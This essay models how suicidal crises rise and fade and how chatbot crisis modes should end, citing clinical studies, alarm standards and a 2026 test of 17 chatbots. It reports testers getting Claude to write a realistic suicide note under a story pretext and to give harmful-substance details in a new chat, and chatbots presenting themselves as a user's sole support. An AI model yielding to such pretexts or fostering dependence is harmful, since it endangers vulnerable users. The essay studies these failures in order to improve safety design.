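These changes went in both directions, so being calm at lunchtime is weak evidence that a person will be calm that evening. Hopelessness and loneliness rose and fell along with suicidal thoughts. But once the researchers took a person's current suicidal thoughts into account, neither helped predict the next rating of those thoughts.

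Surveys sent hours apart can miss a crisis that begins and ends between them. *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) therefore added bursts of surveys ten minutes apart. Over 42 days, 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts completed 20,255 surveys. Ratings of 8 to 10 out of 10 counted as severe. Severe intent and severe desire to die each lasted an estimated 3.0 hours on average, while low desire to die lasted 19.4 hours.

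The estimates depend heavily on how often the researchers surveyed participants. The estimated duration of severe intent was 9.4 hours using only the widely spaced surveys and 1.2 hours using only the closely spaced ones. Each burst of closely spaced surveys covered only an hour, so the lower estimate may not account for long episodes.

Desire and intent also changed at different speeds. A person's current intent helped predict their later intent for only two or three hours, while desire helped predict later desire for about 20 hours. High desire tended to come before high intent, and the link was strongest when they were two to three hours apart. Someone who tells a chatbot at seven that they want to die but wouldn't do anything about it could therefore be in more danger by ten.

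The participants had experienced suicidal thoughts on a median of 1,825 days in their lives, and about two thirds had attempted suicide. Coppersmith and colleagues did not measure suicidal behaviour, so it is unclear whether the danger of an attempt falls as fast as the ratings.

### From thought to attempt

A suicidal crisis can become dangerous within minutes. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 47.6% said that ten minutes or less had passed between their first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt, and 74.4% reported ten minutes or less between the decision and the attempt.

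Other studies found somewhat longer times. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, reports a median of 30 minutes in India, with a quarter of patients taking more than two hours. *When?*, a page from Harvard's Means Matter project, cites a study of people who nearly died in an attempt. Of these, 24% took less than five minutes from decision to attempt, and another 47% took an hour or less.

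These figures measure how soon people acted, not how long the danger lasts in someone who doesn't act, so a chatbot can't assume a user is safe after ten minutes. The patients also had to recall the timing, many of them after an overdose. In Innsbruck, those who took longer than ten minutes to act had a stronger intent to die, so people who died by suicide may have taken longer than the survivors.

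### The months after a crisis

Studies that follow psychiatric patients after they leave hospital show a much slower decline. According to UNSW Sydney, a meta-analysis of 100 such studies, led by its researcher Matthew Large, found 484 suicides per 100,000 patient-years, more than 40 times the global rate. The rate was 1,132 in the first three months after discharge and still averaged 277 in studies that followed patients for more than ten years.

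*Meta-analysis of suicide rates in the first week and the first month* looked more closely at the period just after discharge. Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues (2026), in *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge*, cite pooled rates of about 2,950 per 100,000 person-years for the first week and 2,060 for the first month. These rates are annualised, as *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* points out. In the first week itself, about 57 in 100,000 patients die by suicide, or one in 1,800. The review also notes that people who need a psychiatric hospital are more seriously ill to begin with, so the stay may not be the cause of their higher risk.

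The risk of repeated self-harm falls faster than the risk of suicide. Nguyen, Karemyr and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide*, followed 77,647 young Swedes after their first hospital-treated self-harm. Of these, 8.4% harmed themselves again within a month and 17.3% within a year. Their counts imply that the daily rate of repeated self-harm from the fourth month to the twelfth was about one twelfth of the rate in the first month. The suicide rate only halved, although the first-month figure is based on just 31 deaths. Some of the early repeats may be return visits for the same injury, because the researchers had to infer separate episodes from hospital dates.

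Even when a person's suicidal thoughts change from hour to hour, their average level can stay high for days. In *Suicidal Ideation After Discharge From Psychiatric Hospital*, Ryberg, Diep and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 Norwegian patients five times a day for ten days after discharge. The patients reported suicidal thoughts in 49.2% of the surveys, and the average intensity did not fall over that time. But eight of the 36 never reported any suicidal thoughts, so the average describes few of the patients well.

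A chatbot needs to track both whether the user is in crisis now and how easily they could enter another one, because the two change at different speeds.

### A two-state model of belief

A simple model of the faster change has two states, in crisis and not in crisis. The chatbot can't observe the state directly, so it keeps a belief, b, which is the probability that the user is in crisis now. Time passes in equal steps, here of one hour. The chance that a current crisis ends during a step is r, and the chance that a crisis begins during a step in someone who was not in one is q. After one step, and before any new message, the belief becomes b′:

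b′ = b × (1 − r) + (1 − b) × q

The first part is the probability that the user was in crisis and still is. The second is the probability that they were fine and have since entered a crisis. When a message arrives, the chatbot turns b′ into odds and multiplies them by L, the likelihood ratio of the message:

new odds = (b′ ÷ (1 − b′)) × L

The new belief is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds. It then becomes b for the next step.

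The results from Coppersmith and colleagues give rough values for r and q. If severe intent lasts 3.03 hours on average and is equally likely to end in any hour, then r = 1 − e^(−1/3.03), or about 0.28. With no new messages, the belief moves towards q ÷ (q + r), the share of time such a person spends in crisis. Participants reported severe intent in 6% of surveys, so q is about 0.018.

Suppose the belief is 45%, the figure after an independent second check in the earlier example. An hour later, it falls to 0.45 × 0.72 + 0.55 × 0.018, or about 33%. If the user then sends a message with a likelihood ratio of 0.7, the belief falls to 26%.

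The next table starts from 45% and shows the effect of time alone, assuming that the average user is in crisis 0.05% of the time.

| User and average length of a crisis | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 8 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user, 1.2 hours | 20% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Average user, 3 hours | 32% | 17% | 3% | 0.07% |
| Average user, 9.4 hours | 40% | 33% | 19% | 4% |
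| Recent suicidal thoughts, 3 hours | 33% | 19% | 8% | 6% |

The first three rows use the three estimates for severe intent from the same study. After eight hours, they give beliefs of 0.1%, 3% and 19%, so a designer who took r from just one set of surveys could be badly wrong. All three may also be too fast for a crisis mode, because someone whose intent drops from 8 to 7 has left the severe state but is still not safe.

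### Calm messages as evidence

Suppose 90% of messages from people who are fine are calm, and so are 63% of messages from people in crisis. A calm message then has a likelihood ratio of 0.63 ÷ 0.9 = 0.7. To isolate the effect of calm messages, this calculation ignores r and q and starts again from a 45% belief that the person is in crisis, which is odds of 0.818. Five calm messages multiply the odds by 0.7⁵, or 0.168, and the belief falls to 12%. Ten multiply them by 0.028, and it falls to about 2%.

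Nobody has measured this ratio for chatbot messages. The nearest evidence comes from *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 71 studies of whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts before they died by suicide. As a test for later suicide, expressing such thoughts had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86%. Not expressing them therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.59 ÷ 0.86, or 0.69. In groups outside psychiatric care, which are probably more like a chatbot's users, the ratio was 0.81.

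But those ratios come from clinical assessments and are about suicide over the following years. A single message about the second paragraph of a letter is probably weaker evidence, because nobody has asked the writer how they feel.

If the user is hiding their distress, a calm message is about as likely in a crisis as outside one, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the chatbot's belief hardly changes however many messages arrive. The chatbot usually doesn't know whether the user is hiding anything. Suppose half of people in crisis hide it completely, while each calm message from the other half has a ratio of 0.7. Ten calm messages then have a combined ratio of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.51.

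| Calm messages | Ratio of 0.7 for everyone | Ratio of 0.9 for everyone | Half of people in crisis hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 12% | 33% | 32% |
| 10 | 2% | 22% | 30% |
| 20 | 0.07% | 9% | 29% |

In the last column, calm messages alone can't lower the probability that the user is still in crisis below 29%, because they rule out only the people who would have shown their distress. A simple model that multiplies by 0.7 after each calm message would eventually give a probability close to zero, even though more than a quarter of such users would still be in crisis.

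The figure of half for people who hide their distress is made up, but the clinical studies suggest that many do not show it. In a study in Innsbruck, 63 patients had contact with someone between their first suicidal thought and their attempt. Sixteen said they wished to die and 25 gave what they felt was a hint, so at least 22 did neither. The study left out people who spoke up and got help in time to prevent an attempt, so it probably overstates how often people stay silent.

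Berge and colleagues studied 140 Swedes who died by suicide within three months of leaving a psychiatric hospital. At the last consultation before discharge, doctors had recorded suicidal thoughts in only 23 of them, with no information for another 18. Some patients may have hidden their thoughts, but others may not have had any yet, since the median time to death was 32 days. Either way, a calm conversation was weak evidence that a patient would be safe over the following month.

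### Time and number of messages

Ten messages in two minutes give a crisis much less time to pass than a night's sleep does. In the model, r and q depend on the clock and L depends on the messages, so a system has to store when each message arrived. Ignoring new crises, the chance that a crisis ends within t hours is

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

With r at 0.28 per hour, that chance is about 1% in two minutes, 10% in twenty minutes and 93% in eight hours. If a designer applied r once per message instead, ten messages would lower the belief about an average user from 45% to under 2%, even if the messages all arrived within two minutes and gave no evidence about the user's state. A product that counted only messages would make the opposite mistake when someone came back after a month, treating them as if they had just made the disclosure.

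The person with the resignation letter asks about sleeping tablets twenty minutes after the remark that set off the alarm. The last section put the probability of a crisis at 31% after that question, but it ignored the time and messages in between. Suppose they sent three calm messages about the letter, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.7. The passage of time lowers the probability from 4.3% to 3.9%, and the three messages lower it to 1.4%. If people in crisis are ten times as likely as other people to ask about sleeping tablets, the question raises it to about 12%. That is well below 31%, but still about 24 times the probability for an average user who asks the same question.

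Silence is also hard to interpret. Someone who stops writing may have gone to bed, closed the chat in annoyance or attempted suicide. The model lowers the belief that the person is in crisis during a long gap because most crises pass, but it doesn't distinguish a crisis that passes from one that ends in an attempt. A designer could add an attempt as a separate outcome, though a chatbot would rarely find out which had happened.

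There is also little evidence about nights. Participants in the study by Coppersmith and colleagues chose survey hours to fit around their sleep, so the 93% figure for eight hours is extrapolated from daytime data. People who lie awake may not get better at that rate.

### Repeated crises

The hospital studies show that a crisis can return within weeks, so the two-state model is wrong to treat someone whose crisis has just ended the same as someone who has never had one. Even among 26 participants whose intent was rarely raised, Coppersmith and colleagues counted 67 episodes of raised intent during the six-week study.

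The difference lies mostly in q. When q is 0.018 per hour, a person who is not in crisis has a 35% chance of entering one within the next day. Under the table's assumptions, the chance for an average user is about 0.3%.

One remedy is to keep a second estimate, which changes more slowly, of whether the user belongs to the vulnerable group. Suppose an alarm has a 45% chance of being real, everyone in crisis is like the participants in that study, and everyone else is an average user. A day later, the original crisis has almost certainly passed. But there is still a 45% chance that the user is someone who spends 6% of the time in crisis, so the probability of a crisis then is about 2.7%, or about 55 times the base rate. The two-state model for an average user would give 0.07%.

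The slower belief should also weaken, but over weeks or months rather than hours. In the Swedish self-harm data, risk appears to fall steeply after the first month and then slowly for a long time, so a single constant rate of decline would fit poorly.

A similar problem with a constant r is that it implies a crisis that has lasted ten hours is as likely to end in the next hour as one that began five minutes ago. In Innsbruck, many patients acted within ten minutes, but a smaller group had thought about suicide for at least a day. If some people have short crises and others have long ones, a crisis that has lasted all day is probably one of the long ones, and the belief should fall more slowly.

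### Messages that depend on one another

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each message brings new evidence. Ten requests to shorten sentences in the same letter mostly repeat one piece of evidence, that the person can work on the letter. If the ten carry as much information as two independent messages, the estimated risk falls from 45% to 29%, not to the 2% calculated by treating all ten as independent.

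A company could estimate this from labelled conversations by measuring the ratio for whole stretches of calm messages instead of multiplying the ratios for single messages. It would need to know whether each user was still in crisis at the end of the conversation, which a transcript alone often won't show. If clinicians label quiet users as safe, the estimate will make calm messages look more reassuring than they are.

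### The effect of the chatbot's reply

What the user writes next also depends on what the chatbot has just said. Suppose it asks an open question about how they are doing, and 95% of people who are fine say so, but 40% of people in crisis also say they are fine. "I'm fine" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.42 and lowers the estimated probability of a crisis from 45% to 26%. If the chatbot has instead just shown its third helpline banner, and 80% of people in crisis say they are fine to make the banners stop, the ratio is 0.84 and the probability falls only to 41%.

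A chatbot that never asks how the user is doing can make the opposite mistake. If it talks only about the letter, the user will reply only about the letter, whatever state they are in. Those replies partly reflect the chatbot's choice of subject, so a system that counts them as signs of recovery can overestimate how much the user has recovered.

The model's replies can also affect how long a crisis lasts. A good conversation might help it pass, which would raise r, while a cold refusal might prolong it. Both the ratios and r therefore depend on how the model responds, and a company that rewrites its crisis messages would have to estimate them again.

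## When to leave the mode

A chatbot that estimates current risk well still needs a rule for ending its crisis mode. The five basic rules rest on different assumptions about how risk changes over time.

| Exit rule | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reset at every message | Someone in danger shows it in every message | The chatbot forgets a disclosure before a risky question |
| Fixed timeout | All crises last about equally long | The mode ends too early in a long crisis and prolongs every false alarm |
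| Gradual decay | Risk falls at a steady, known rate | The rate is wrong, or a second crisis starts without any new sign |
| Exit on evidence of safety | People who are safe show it, and people in danger don't pretend | People in danger say they are fine, and people who never were in danger don't know they have to |
| Latching until a person resets the mode | Silence doesn't mean safety, and someone suitable will check | Nobody checks, so the mode never ends |

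ChatGPT's router resets at every message, which keeps false alarms short. But if one in seven messages from a person in crisis showed signs of danger, the mode would be off for the other six.

A timeout is easy to build and explain, but its length is hard to choose. Suppose crises last three hours on average, which is what Coppersmith and colleagues estimated for severe suicidal intent, and are equally likely to end at any time. A one-hour timeout would end the mode before the crisis was over in 72% of cases. Cutting that to 5% would require a nine-hour timeout, and every false alarm would then last nine hours too. With the same study's higher estimate of 9.4 hours, the timeout would have to be 28 hours.

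If the estimated risk decays over time, the mode lasts longer after a strong alarm than after a weak one. For example, if the estimate halves every two hours and the mode ends at 3%, it lasts about five and a half hours after an alarm at 20% and about ten hours after one at 90%. But decay alone still depends only on elapsed time, so the estimate would keep falling for someone who was getting worse and had stopped writing.

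As evidence of safety, the user might say that the thoughts have passed, that a friend has come over, or that they have given their tablets to someone else. The chatbot can't verify any of this. And if the person with the resignation letter was only talking about the job, they have no such thoughts to recover from and no tablets to give away. A designer who uses this rule has to accept an explanation such as "the job, I mean" as evidence, or people who set off the trigger by mistake will find it hardest to leave the mode.

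### Latching alarms in hospitals

For decades, medical equipment designers have had to choose between latching and non-latching alarm signals. CENELEC's *EN 60601-1-8:2007*, the European edition of the international standard IEC 60601-1-8, defines both. A latching signal stops only when the operator deliberately stops it, while a non-latching signal stops by itself when the event that triggered it ends. The standard also distinguishes the signal, such as a sound or a light, from the alarm condition, which is the system's finding that a hazard may exist.

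Some of the most serious heart alarms latch, meaning that they keep sounding after the rhythm returns to normal, until a clinician silences them. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* gives the examples, on Philips monitors, of asystole, in which the heart stops beating, and ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that pumps almost no blood. Latching makes sense because a patient whose heart has just stopped needs an examination even if it has started again.

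Latching also protects against a sensor that stops signaling while the danger remains. According to Blackline Safety's *Optional LEL Latching Alarm*, the company's latching option for explosive gas was originally designed for an older kind of sensor. In rare cases, a sudden very high concentration could stop such a sensor from working, so it would give one very high reading and then none, even though the gas was still there. A chatbot receives much the same pattern when a user describes a suicide plan and then stops writing.

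The comparison fails on who can reset the alarm. A nurse can walk to the bed and look at the patient, but in a chat the only person present is the user. If the user can reset the mode, someone in danger can switch it off when they most need it. The alternative is to let only staff reset it. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a latched mode each week and each reset took ten minutes, the company would need about 4,400 people, each spending 30 hours a week on resets. A latch that only staff can release is therefore practical only for rare and serious measures, such as suspending an account after a threat to kill someone.

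### Enter at 20%, leave at 3%

A mode with a single threshold can switch on and off repeatedly when the estimated risk stays close to it. Hysteresis prevents this by using a higher threshold to enter the mode than to leave it. For example, a strong form of crisis mode, in which the chatbot sets the user's task aside to talk about their safety, could start when the estimated risk reaches 20% and end when it falls below 3%. The remark in the resignation letter, at 4.3%, would not start this mode, though it would still justify a caring question. The table covers another user over nine messages.

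| Message | Estimated risk | One threshold at 20% | Enter at 20%, leave at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Off | Off |
| 2 | 22% | On | On |
| 3 | 17% | Off | On |
| 4 | 24% | On | On |
| 5 | 16% | Off | On |
| 6 | 21% | On | On |
| 7 | 12% | Off | On |
| 8 | 6% | Off | On |
| 9 | 2% | Off | Off |

The mode changes six times with one threshold, but only twice with two. With one, the chatbot would set the task aside, return to it, and set it aside again, although the risk hardly changed between the second message and the sixth. Instrument makers use two thresholds for the same reason. *Alarm Latching*, part of an instrument manual, describes a "dead band" that stops a relay from switching on and off repeatedly when a reading is close to the alarm's setting.

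Hysteresis has two drawbacks. The model treats two users with the same estimated risk of 10% differently if only one of them has been above 20%. False alarms also last longer. If each calm message has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, one message brings a user at 20% back under a single 20% threshold, but it takes six to bring them below a 3% exit threshold.

### What the gap should depend on

The gap between the two thresholds is worth this drawback only if changing modes or leaving crisis mode too early does some harm. Let C be the harm from one needless reply in crisis mode and B the benefit of one needed reply in that mode. If there were no other harms, both thresholds would be C ÷ (B + C), as for a single response.

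Now suppose that a decision to enter or leave holds for n messages. Entering has a one-off cost S₁, since the user loses their place in the letter and may be startled. Leaving has a one-off cost S₂. A premature exit does further harm E if the person is still in crisis, perhaps because they conclude that the chatbot has lost interest and don't bring it up again. The chatbot should then

enter if p > (n × C + S₁) ÷ (n × (B + C))

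leave if p < (n × C − S₂) ÷ (n × (B + C) + E)

where p is the probability that the person is in crisis. The example below counts everything in needless replies, so C is 1. It assumes that B is 9, n is 10, entering costs 10, leaving costs 4 and a premature exit costs 100.

| Costs included | Enter above | Leave below |
|---|---|---|
| Only B and C | 10% | 10% |
| Also the costs of switching | 20% | 6% |
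| Also the harm of a premature exit | 20% | 3% |

All of these costs are invented, and the formulas ignore the cost of any later switches, but designers can still use them to see how the thresholds move. If a decision holds for 100 messages instead of 10, the one-off costs matter less, and the thresholds move to 11% and 8.7%. If the cost of leaving is 10 or more in the original example, the lower threshold falls to zero, so the model should stay in the mode once it has entered.

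A designer can also narrow the gap by making the change less abrupt. A chatbot that finishes the paragraph before asking how the person is doing has a lower S₁ than one that stops halfway. Some responses need no gap. Users notice a change in whether a chatbot will discuss lethal doses only if they ask about them, so the chatbot can compare the risk with a single threshold each time someone asks.

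### Seventeen chatbots after a refusal

Chatbots leave their crisis modes in very different ways, as Nepal and colleagues found in the September 2026 test in which the user ended up talking about castles. They ran 150 conversations with each of the 17 chatbots, from eight companies, and published the results in October. Clinicians on the team helped adapt 15 opening disclosures from the Columbia scale. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed thoughts of killing oneself, and five expressed an intention to act.

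A referral was any suggestion to contact a person or service outside the chat or to be near someone. The simulated user refused again only if the chatbot's last reply had contained a referral.

The first reply contained a referral in 99.7% of conversations, but the chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending help after refusals. Persistence, the number of refusals after which a chatbot still recommended help, averaged 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, while 27.4% of all conversations still included a referral after the tenth. The companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent.

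About half of the conversations contained another referral after the change of subject. For a given chatbot, a stated intention to act raised the odds of this about tenfold compared with a passive wish to be dead. The raw rates, 68.4% and 40.0% respectively, imply odds only about three times as high because they combine chatbots whose behaviour depended on the disclosure with those that nearly always or hardly ever returned to the subject. Intent had much less effect on persistence, adding only 1.26 refusals on average.

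Recommending help and asking whether the user was safe turned out to be separate behaviours.

| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral after ten refusals | Conversations with a referral after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies after the change of subject that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
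| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 22.7% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Opus 5.5 asked in every reply to a refusal, though it had nearly always stopped recommending help by then. Across all 17 chatbots, how persistently a chatbot recommended help had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how often it asked about safety after the change of subject. A safety test that counted only referrals would rank Gemini 3.7 Flash as the most careful chatbot and Opus 5.5 as the least.

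Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help, only 2.0% asked why the user was refusing it. The chatbots that stopped urging it soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. That may comfort someone who won't talk to anybody else, but it could also make them less likely to talk to other people.

Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and in every pair the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs and was already close to zero in both Claude pairs. Newer models may be better at respecting a refusal, or they may be abandoning people too soon. The study can't show which, because it didn't measure what helps users, and nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be.

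The count of renewed referrals is also fairly crude, because a single mention in reply to "Can we talk about something else?" has the same weight as a hotline number repeated after every line of a conversation about castles. A language model coded the other behaviours, and one human rater who checked 100 replies agreed with 90.9% of its judgements.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes Claude differently. In early 2026, testers from this US non-profit, which rates media for families, posed as teenagers and found that Claude kept pointing them towards help even when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. They did not publish how often this happened. They used older models in Claude's own app, which adds Anthropic's instructions about distress. Either the older models or the added instructions could explain why Claude seems so much more persistent in these tests.

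### Five hard cases

A user who has set off the trigger may write "I was joking". Many people with suicidal thoughts deny having them, so this only about halves the odds of a crisis. After the remark in the resignation letter, the risk is then 2.2%. After an alarm confirmed by a second check, the risk falls from 45% to 29%, still far above the 3% at which the strong crisis mode ends. The chatbot should accept the explanation politely in both cases, since arguing would mostly teach people to say less, but it should treat the next risky question differently in each.

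A student whose estimated risk is 45% might switch to algebra homework. That is about as informative as any other calm message, and with a likelihood ratio of 0.7 it lowers the risk only to 36%. If crisis mode required setting tasks aside, the chatbot would then refuse to help with the homework, even though the student may badly need an ordinary evening. The chatbot should do the algebra and ask once more, at a natural pause, whether the student is safe. If the student had said they were going to kill themselves tonight, it should ask before starting the algebra.

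Suppose the student asks an hour later how many painkillers are dangerous. Over that hour, the probability that the student is in crisis has fallen from 45% to about 32%. If people in crisis are ten times as likely as others to ask this, the question raises the probability to 82%. A chatbot that reset at every message would estimate 0.5%, and one with a one-hour timeout would have just left crisis mode. The student's chatbot should withhold the dangerous amount and ask directly about suicide. It can still give the maximum safe dose printed on the packet, because someone with a bad headache may accidentally harm themselves without it.

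A novelist may set off the trigger with every chapter about a suicidal character. A timeout would restart each time, and a latch would never release. Hospital alarms are a better model. Under the 2020 amendment to the alarm standard (IEC, 2020), a nurse can acknowledge an active alarm, which silences it until the condition ends or a set time passes. New alarms still sound. A chatbot could treat "it's for my novel" as an acknowledgment and stop showing banners for the manuscript, while still reacting if the novelist writes that they feel like the character.

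The chatbot should still decline some requests after the acknowledgement. Common Sense Media's testers got Claude to write a realistic suicide note by saying it was for a story, and to write other material it declined when they asked directly. A scene rarely needs an accurate lethal dose, so the chatbot can help with the chapter and leave the dose vague.

The fifth case is the user who returns the next day. In Common Sense Media's tests, Claude refused to give details about harmful substances to testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, then gave them when the testers opened a new chat, sometimes even with its memory features on. A day after an alarm with a 45% chance of being real, the risk is about 2.7%, which is too low to justify showing a crisis banner when the user asks for a recipe. If the user asks about the same substance again, the risk rises to about 22%, and the chatbot's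 memory should include the reason for the earlier refusal.

### Separate durations

In all five cases, some responses should end well before others. Engineers build other systems this way. ACHR News, a trade publication for heating and cooling engineers, describes a hospital cooling unit that closes a valve and sounds an alarm when its drip pan fills. Once the pan drains, the valve reopens so that the room doesn't overheat, but the alarm stays on until someone comes to look, because the pan will probably fill again.

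A crisis mode could similarly end in stages:

| Response | When it could end |
|---|---|
| Giving a helpline number | After one or two mentions, until there is a new sign of danger |
| Asking about safety | After a clear answer, with one more question later if the user stated an intention to act |
| Setting the task aside | When the risk falls below 3%, or when the user asks to move on and is in no immediate danger |
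| Withholding details about methods | When the risk, including the risk of another crisis, would stay below 2% even after such a question |

The main argument for giving the banner and the silent caution about methods separate durations is that a lasting banner disrupts a harmless user far more. If such a user asks about methods once in 2,000 messages, keeping both on for 100 messages would interrupt them with the banner 100 times, but the caution would have only a 5% chance of affecting them.

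Repetition may also do little for someone in danger. The IEC amendment uses the term "clinically nonactionable" for alarm signals about something the operator already knows, and describes them as bad for the operator's performance and patient safety. By that standard, repeating a helpline number is useless, while asking the user why they don't want to call would at least add something new.

Stopping the repeats of the hotline number early is a reasonable guess, but no study has compared chatbots that keep repeating it with chatbots that stop, and someone who refuses help four times may accept it the fifth time. Giving each response its own duration also makes the mode harder to test. If four responses can each be on or off, a company has 16 combinations to check, and a model that follows written instructions may lose track of which responses apply.

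Caution that continues without a visible notice can also confuse people. A user who sees the chatbot return to its usual manner may assume the matter is closed, then get an unexplained refusal two days later when asking about medication. A single mode with a visible notice would be easier to understand. Still, the chatbot should explain the refusal when it happens rather than keep banners on for two days.

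Two or three durations are probably enough. The important distinction is between responses that intrude on every message and those that apply only when the user asks a risky question. A company that finds even this too complicated could end the visible mode early and keep only the caution about methods.

### Seeing and correcting the record

A model that stays cautious after visibly leaving crisis mode relies on a record the user may not know about, and that record can itself do harm. A note about suicidal thoughts is sensitive health information, and a parent, partner or employer with access to the account might read it. The company can limit the harm by storing a date, a level of concern and an expiry date instead of the user's words, and by deleting the note once it would no longer change any reply.

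Claude keeps a background profile of each user, which the user can view, edit or delete. Common Sense Media calls this control a genuine privacy feature but also a danger for teenagers, because they can remove what Claude remembers about their age or about sensitive conversations and may then get less restricted answers.

Hospitals settle this conflict differently. If a monitor keeps a log of alarms, the IEC amendment generally bars the nurse from editing or deleting entries while the equipment is monitoring the same patient. The manufacturer may let the nurse add comments, in which case the log should record who wrote them and when. But the hospital log protects a patient from someone else's mistakes, whereas a chatbot user who wants to delete an entry is the person it describes, and so has a much stronger claim to delete it than the nurse has.

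Adults should probably be allowed to delete a note about their suicidal thoughts. Someone determined to remove it can open a new account or use another chatbot, and people who know they can't delete anything may tell the chatbot less. The case for blocking deletion for a short period is stronger for teenagers, whose parents may have chosen the product for its safeguards.

Comments would be useful at any age. The person with the resignation letter could write "I was talking about my job" next to the remark, and the system could then count that as evidence, as it would have in the original chat, without having to erase the remark.

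None of this helps users who don't know that a record exists. If an alarm system makes its own decisions, CENELEC's standard requires its instructions to outline how it detects a problem and how it raises or lowers an alarm's priority. A chatbot company could publish a similar outline for its crisis mode, including how long each response lasts, without revealing which words trigger it. When an old disclosure leads to a refusal, the chatbot could also briefly mention the disclosure and ask whether it still applies. For instance, it could write that it is being careful about doses because of what the user said on Sunday.
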